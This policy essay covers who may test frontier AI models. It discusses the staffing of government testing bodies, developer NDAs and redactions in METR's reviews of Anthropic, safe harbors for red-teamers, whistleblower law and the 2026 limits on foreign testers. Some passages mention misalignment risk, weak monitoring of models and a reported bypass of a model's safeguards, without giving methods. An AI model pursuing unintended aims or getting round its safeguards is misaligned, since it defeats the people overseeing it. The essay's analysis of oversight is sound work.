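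AI companies pay far more than CAISI or UK AISI. In 2025, Anthropic's advertised salaries for safety research posts in the United States commonly started at about $300,000, excluding any shares. That is about 50% more than the most CAISI could offer in 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus equity. That is a senior post, so its salary is little guide to what ordinary evaluators earn. Company pay may also have risen since these posts were advertised. With its allowance, the top of UK AISI's scale is worth about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which is roughly what CAISI can offer without an allowance.

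Public bodies must lose some candidates to a pay gap of this size, but the people they hire aren't necessarily the worst ones. UK AISI offers things that a company can't, such as early access to several competing developers' models and research free of product pressure. People who care about those things may make better independent evaluators than people who care most about money. The loss is probably greatest among mid-career specialists with families and mortgages in London or San Francisco, and among those who know how a particular developer trains its models, because that developer is bidding for them.

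### CAISSI's budget and its lost directors

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. At the top salary of $197,200, that would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for computing, offices or pensions. On 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed six teams, including those for cyber, chemical and biological work, and marked all of them as not hiring, so opening its posts to foreigners that day would not have added any staff.

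The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department was less specific, saying it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting head.

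If the Post's account is right, past employment at one company was disqualifying. There is a reasonable case for some restriction of this kind, because a director who still holds a developer's shares, or hopes to return there, may go easy on that company. But a rule meant to protect independence would apply to former staff of every developer and start with the financial interests already covered by federal disclosure forms. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which would make the restriction a political test rather than a test for conflicts of interest.

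A consistently applied ban on former developer staff would also exclude most people with experience of testing the strongest models, because the companies do most of that testing. UK AISI, by contrast, recruited Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, from Google DeepMind, and he had earlier worked at OpenAI. The removal was a single case and concerned a director rather than a tester, but it could still discourage Anthropic's staff from applying.

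More recently, the White House asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that findings could now be softened for political reasons or to please the industry. Supporters expect the arrangement to bring the centre more attention and possibly more money. In June, just after the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued that cuts to federal agencies undermined trust in their ability to oversee AI.

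### Who can take part in the classified tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the testing of AI models' most advanced cyber abilities towards the intelligence and security agencies. The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process":

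- the Treasury
- the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations
- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA

The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Developers who choose to participate can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they help choose. Trump explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence. The text does not mention CAISI, and its parent, NIST, has only a consulting role.

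The order contains no nationality rule, but classifying the benchmark excludes nearly all foreigners from working on it, because federal rules reserve security clearances for US citizens, with narrow exceptions. Classification also excludes most American AI researchers. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Access to the models comes with confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements.

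This arrangement has advantages for testing cyberattack abilities. NSA staff know how hostile states break into networks, and can judge whether a model's abilities would add anything to what those states already do. They can also test a model against secret weaknesses without revealing those weaknesses to anyone. Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as adequate, but the 30 days are a maximum.

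The drawback is that few people can notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. It also notes that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. If the threshold were set too high, a dangerous model would fall outside the process without outsiders knowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the resources for benchmarking and the roles of the organisations involved are unclear in the order. Gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems also creates a target for thieves. Restricting who may test the models reduces the risk of a leak through a tester, but it doesn't remove the risk of theft from those systems.

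The framework remains largely secret. In August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it as built in private. The government released 132 pages in September, after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

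### The June halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

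The Journal connected the halt to growing national-security concerns. Some such concerns would be legitimate. Criminals could use a report that ranks models by how well they break into networks to choose one, and developers could train their models on published test tasks, which would make the test invalid.

In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd accepted part of this argument and rejected its conclusion (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal or sabotage American technology, and called the NSA's expertise critical. But he argued that CAISI's public findings help other researchers, and that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

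Anybody can download DeepSeek's models and attack them, so publishing reports on their weaknesses gives a hostile state little that it couldn't discover for itself. It also warns companies that might otherwise install the models. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unreleased American model with a newly found ability. A pause on all model reports covers both cases, so it goes further than security requires.

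CAISSI still publishes on methods. In late November it asked for public comments on NIST's draft guidance for uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Outsiders can therefore criticise the centre's views on how to run these studies, but they can't check whether its findings about a particular model are correct.

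### The European Union: citizenship for staff, independence for experts

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. Its staff are hired under the EU's general employment rules, which require citizenship of a member state unless the institution grants an exception. British and American evaluators without EU citizenship, including those at UK AISI, would normally be ineligible.

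Outside experts can also take part in oversight under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Article 68 creates a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Panel members must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. The Commission's 2025 implementing rules cap the panel at 60 members and reserve at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of EU states and their partners in the European Economic Area, so up to 12 members of a full panel could come from elsewhere.

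The independence rule screens people by employer, as did the filter that reportedly lost Burns the directorship, but it covers all companies equally and anyone can read it in advance. Academics often take grants, consulting work or free computing from developers, so a strict reading of independence would exclude many of those who know the models best, while a loose reading would admit people whose next grant depends on the company they are judging. Who is excluded will depend largely on how the Commission treats past and minor ties.

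### What hiring documents leave out

Vacancy notices reliably show who may apply to a testing body, but they are poor evidence of who works there. UK AISI has an open nationality rule, but its staff could still come almost entirely from Britain, and only staffing figures would show whether they do. AISI monitors the diversity of its applicants, so it may already have some of the relevant numbers.

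The people these rules keep out are harder to count, because many never apply. A non-citizen who reads that a post requires US citizenship will not apply, and so appears in no record of rejected candidates. The same is true of an engineer who sees the salary and takes a job at a company instead. A count of people who failed vetting would therefore understate the effect of these rules, perhaps greatly. It would help if testing bodies published how many applicants they lose at each stage, how many withdraw while waiting for clearance, and how long posts stay vacant.

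Even with full recruitment figures, no one could tell which flaws the people who weren't hired would have found. A long vacancy in a biology team suggests that the team tested less than it planned, but the skipped tests might have found nothing. Outsiders also can't see what the people CAISSI did hire have found while its model reports stay unpublished.

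## Non-disclosure agreements and control over what testers may publish

Administration officials reportedly ordered CAISI, a government office, to halt its model reports. AI companies can't give orders to outside testers, so they use contracts to control what testers publish. The companies rarely publish these contracts, and most of what outsiders know comes from testers' descriptions, disputes, and similar agreements elsewhere in the software industry.

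### What a testing agreement can restrict

An agreement can keep a test's funding secret. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI recruited mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. OpenAI funded the work, but the contract barred Epoch from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Some of the mathematicians reportedly said they weren't sure they would have taken part had they known. Epoch called its lack of openness a mistake.

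Keeping the existence of reviews secret also makes it harder to notice when a developer blocks reports. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, only one of them critical. If they knew that ten reviews had taken place, they could at least ask about the missing three.

Restrictions on methods cover prompts, code and procedures. Developers want to keep effective attacks from spreading, but testers also have secrets, such as benchmark questions that must stay out of training data. A tester who works through the developer's interface reveals those questions in readable form, and developers almost never hand over the model's weights instead. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on this problem by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors. Trask's team used a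 method meant to protect both sides in a live test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Such a method could make some NDAs unnecessary, though it wouldn't settle who may publish the results.

Software companies have long restricted what testers may publish. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then forbade its customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. AI developers usually restrict findings through publication review, which ranges from a right to remove particular secrets to a right to veto the whole report.

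An embargo on a tester's findings does little harm if it ends when the model is released and the tester can warn the developer beforehand, but one with no end date can become a permanent ban. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers have no equivalent deadline in common use, partly because many flaws in a model have no clean fix.

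A contract can also forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. It is not publicly known whether developers have imposed similar terms on third-party evaluators.

Finally, an agreement can require testers to notify the developer, or get its consent, before they talk to a regulator. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's staff agreements did this. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible breach of securities law, but the rule doesn't cover reports of a dangerous model that involve no such breach.

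### Who refuses to sign and who signs and stays silent

A restriction shrinks the pool of evaluators when people see it in advance and can't accept it. A veto over results will put off most academics, and a ban on working for rival developers will put off consultants who live on short contracts. If the agreement makes testers liable for any leak, a small non-profit may not be able to afford the risk. Journalists can rarely promise to keep their findings secret.

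A publication veto can also restrict testers by nationality, even if the company never mentions nationality. US export law exempts "fundamental research", which scientists are free to publish. A university that gives a sponsor a veto over its results can lose this exemption. If the project involves controlled technology, the university may then need a licence before foreign students can work on it. A short review to check for the sponsor's own secrets does not have this effect. A company that insists on a veto may therefore lose the foreign students as well as the professor.

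Other testers will accept almost any terms. Commercial contractors and raters are paid whether or not anyone reads the report, and raters' platforms commonly require NDAs. Redactions and embargoes don't deter these testers, but they do stop the findings from getting out. The testing still has some value as oversight, because the developer learns about the flaw and may fix it. But it is harder for outsiders to check the findings or put pressure on a developer that would rather not fix the flaw.

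The same clause changes the mix of testers as well as their number, because it drives away people who depend on publishing and keeps people who depend on the developer's money. The size of this shift is unknown because developers don't publish figures on how many people turn down their terms.

### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews by the non-profit METR give an unusually clear view of how these terms work in practice.

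*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter the review's conclusions.

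METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

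Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR's unredacted review corrects this, but it relies on examples that nobody else may see, so readers still can't tell what went wrong in them or how serious it was.

The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

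METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

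Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

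METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. Without this right, readers could not have distinguished a complete report from one with most of its evidence redacted. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers still can't check the parts of the assessment that depend most on judgement. A sceptic might suspect that Anthropic's models have merely become better at benchmarks, or that new staff and better management explain more of the speed-up than AI does. METR considered such possibilities using evidence that readers can't see. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a figure quite different from 80%.

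METR's access revealed details the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the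 July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the report without redactions. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee of Parliament.

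Byrne makes a good point. Anthropic's reason for secrecy makes sense, since a company that fears a race in AI research should not want to give its rivals better methods. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which redactions serve which purpose, though someone who read the full text in confidence could. Parliamentary committees do sometimes leak, which is a reason to choose a reader with better security, such as UK AISI.

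### Redactions that mattered less

Most of METR's published work has had much less redacted. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was missing and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted this.

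| METR report | What readers are missing | Importance for the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (2025) | Details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context on an interim report | None, according to METR |
| Four-company pilot (early 2026) | Varies by company | None, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment review (October 2026) | Nothing from the review itself, but examples from Anthropic's internal report | Changed METR's view of the monitoring |
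| Research acceleration (November 2026) | Intermediate measures, progress in algorithms, bottlenecks, forecasts | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI has described its general practice as a "confidentiality and accuracy review" of assessors' reports before publication. The confidentiality check can be narrow, because the developer only has to identify the secrets it wants removed. The accuracy check is useful because outside testers sometimes misunderstand systems they have known for only a few days. But if publication requires the developer's approval, the developer can treat a disagreement about what a result means as a question of accuracy and decide who is right. It would be safer to let the developer correct factual errors and publish its objections alongside the report.

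Some criticism of Anthropic has become public despite controls on publication. METR (2026) published its finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. But METR is the best-known organisation of its kind, and blocking one of its reports would be embarrassing. A small evaluator has less leverage. Even METR depends on developers for access and free use of their models (it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). It acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

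### When secrecy is justified

The main argument for NDAs is that companies will give more access to evaluators who sign them. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore offers evaluators deep access and lets them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It decided to embed a METR team in the company for this reason. METR's two autumn reviews support the argument, because METR could not have learned about the withheld examples or the private estimate without promising some confidentiality.

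Evaluators are also targets for thieves, so a developer has reason to ask them for confidentiality or decent security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses.

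How much secrecy is justified depends on whether it covers details or conclusions, and on whether it ends. If a tester finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, a time limit works well, because publishing the prompt before the developer fixes the problem helps attackers, but publishing it afterwards helps other developers defend their own models. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret permanently, because they remain hazardous after the developer has fixed the model. Testers can still tell the public that the model gave dangerous help and how often.

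Secrecy about conclusions is harder to justify. A short delay can be reasonable before a release or while a fix is under way, since criminals who learn that a model helps with weapons will know which model to try. Without a time limit, the people exposed to the risk may never hear about it. Anthropic's November redactions are mostly easier to justify, because METR could state its conclusions. But White gave no date for releasing the details, and information about how to train models faster probably loses much of its commercial value within a few years. Anthropic could have promised to review each redaction after, say, a year.

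Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their judgements, not just their conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, observes that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and that outside scientists need evidence to take part in setting standards. Publishing evidence also lets readers assess the evaluators themselves, since they can't easily tell from a verdict alone whether a tester did careful work or did the company a favour.

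Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but METR withheld its prompts and code. Readers can most need the same evidence that developers most want to protect, and separating details from conclusions doesn't solve that problem.

An independent second reader can help check whether redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) did a similar review in March of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions against four criteria. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR seems to have reviewed the redactions in METR's own November assessment.

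### Testing without an agreement

Someone who never signs an NDA can still be bound by the terms of service that every user accepts. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions) without prior authorisation. These rules exist to stop misuse, but they also forbid much of what red-teamers do.

The most likely penalty for testers is a suspended account. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its model reproduced film stills. Lawsuits against researchers are rarer, but fear of one can stop a doctoral student without legal support. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear whether it covers tests for bias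 or harmful advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the rules against breaking digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from companies' own terms.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, asks companies to make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, with an independent body or an appeals process to decide who qualifies. The second promise matters as much as the first, because researchers can't test without an account. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

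Longpre and many of the same researchers extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a centre to pass each report to every company it affects. The centre would help because a prompt that defeats one AI model often works on others, so a report sent to only one developer under an NDA can leave the others vulnerable.

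Protection has improved since then but remains uneven. OpenAI extended its safe harbor in 2024 to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who report security flaws under its disclosure policy, and pays for some jailbreaks in bounty programmes with their own rules. Under its AI bounty, revised in October 2025, Google pays for attacks that steal data or make a system take unwanted actions, but it refers complaints about harmful content to an ordinary feedback form. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research, which companies may adopt.

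The gaps in protection for testers follow the traditional boundary between security and content. A researcher who shows that a chatbot can leak passwords is fairly well protected, but one who shows that it encourages suicide in Portuguese may have broken the terms of service to prove it and can be less sure how the company will respond. These rules limit who does open-ended red-teaming, the work that benefits most from having many varied testers.

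### When a tester wants to warn the authorities

Whistleblower law can override an NDA, but it mostly protects employees. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

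SB 53 protects reports made inside the company, to California's attorney general or to federal authorities, but not reports published in a blog post. It also doesn't cover third-party evaluators, because they aren't the developer's employees. A METR researcher visiting Anthropic would therefore lack the protection that an Anthropic risk assessor would have when reporting the same alarming result.

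Outside testers have some other defences in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets anyone, including a contractor, reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. This is little help if the danger a tester finds breaks no law. A court might also refuse to enforce an NDA that hides a serious threat to the public, but few testers would want to risk their savings on that.

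European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, covers self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. Someone who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The directive protects public disclosure in narrower circumstances, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

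Developers could close much of the American gap themselves by adding a sentence to their testing agreements that permits evaluators to report serious dangers to named authorities. This would do them very little harm, since the authorities would keep the developers' secrets.

### What an audit card would disclose

Even if some secrecy is necessary, readers need to know what terms a tester worked under. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer and colleagues proposed disclosing this in a standard card that accompanies an evaluation. The card covers who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

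METR's November assessment already contains much of what a card would ask for. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Subject | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Pay | No payment from Anthropic; free use of its models, mostly for analysing data |
| Conflicts of interest | One team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it; a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work |
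| Scope | Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety |
| Publication terms | Anthropic alone could decide to redact non-public information |

The entry on scope shows that a developer can control what testers examine as well as what they publish. Anthropic dropped the check on the division of computing before METR had reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. A reader who looked only at the redactions would not learn that the question had come up.

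Evaluators fill in the cards, and those who fear losing access may describe the terms too favorably. It would help if developers published their standard testing agreements, so that readers could compare them with the cards. The cards also cover only the evaluators who took part, so developers would have to report how many they approached and how many declined the terms.

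## What happened when foreign testers lost access in 2026

In 2026 the US government restricted testers by nationality, even if they were willing to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In June it barred foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models. In September it reportedly asked American developers not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

These events are close to a natural experiment, in which researchers compare results with and without a change they didn't control. Most of the dates are well established, but the only accounts of some decisions behind the events come from unnamed officials.

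| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone | Anthropic and an unnamed US official |
| 26 June | The department exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Anthropic, in part |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order | Press reports |
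| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes only to US organisations, and UK AISI does not test it before release | Anthropic and UK AISI's director |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI | An unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | Nobody at the time |
| Early November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, after UK AISI has tested a pre-release version | UK AISI |

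### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

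The order followed a dispute about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way to bypass the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a bypass that worked broadly.

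An outside tester could have helped settle the dispute. UK AISI was an obvious choice, since it had just tested the safeguards and earns nothing from Anthropic's sales, but the order shut out its staff. CAISI's American employees could in principle have checked the claim, but officials had reportedly just told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. The public therefore had to choose between Anthropic's account and the government's without seeing the government's evidence.

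### How an export rule reaches a developer's own staff

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It can send them without issuing a public rule, and it doesn't publish them.

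Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens Mythos 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, Anthropic has exported it to Canada. Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that the rule can extend to contractors and to internal tools that pass requests to the model. A testing company would therefore need to know the nationality of everyone who could reach the model through its software.

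Deemed export rules are based on the idea that people take what they learn home with them. This makes more sense for an engineer who studies the design of a jet engine than for a safety tester, because querying a model through an interface shows how it answers rather than how to build one. But if a model can write working attacks on software, its answers may themselves be worth protecting.

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees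 in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

The order was also much broader than one of its legal grounds, the risk that technology would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered every foreigner, so a tester employed by the British government needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Whether a French engineer could use the model now depended on their employer. The government ignored nationality once it trusted the employer, so nationality had probably been a crude substitute for trust. Although Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards, the exemption did not cover it, perhaps because Anthropic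 sold it to the general public.

### What the June order cost

Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Those who did not obtain a licence also lost access to Fable 5 for up to eighteen days. In its statement, Anthropic did not say how many of its safety staff this affected or what they had been working on. The safety staff had presumably finished the launch evaluations, so they are more likely to have missed follow-up testing and repairs to the safeguards.

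ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to get the controls lifted, so the repairs were urgent. The controls may have kept some of the people who knew Fable 5's safeguards well from using the model while their colleagues worked on it.

However, undiscovered flaws did less harm than usual during this period because no customer could use the models. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 on the same day that the government approved restoring it to a group of US organisations. The order therefore seems to have delayed safety work without leaving customers using a model that Anthropic's foreign staff could not test.

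The June episode is also weak evidence about the effect of nationality, because Americans outside Anthropic lost access to the models too. If testing suffered in those weeks, the shutdown may have contributed as much as the exclusion of foreigners.

The eighteen-day order may have delayed the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which began testing an older Anthropic model only in September, but it cannot by itself explain months of talks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. That reluctance may extend to ENISA, although it doesn't enforce the AI Act.

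### One launch without British testers

When UK AISI was excluded from Mythos 5.1 in September, similar American organisations kept their access, which made this a clearer test of what happens when only foreign testers lose it. ITPro reports that UK AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In April, it had been the only government body outside the United States to receive an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced that model, and that security experts cited them widely.

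Developers give UK AISI their models voluntarily, so keeping it out this time did not take a law. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts.

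The White House's request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. When it launched the model, the company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. But Anthropic declined to comment on the request, and it's unclear whether it came before the launch. At about the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. OpenAI may have waited until US agencies had finished with the model, or the White House may have made its request later.

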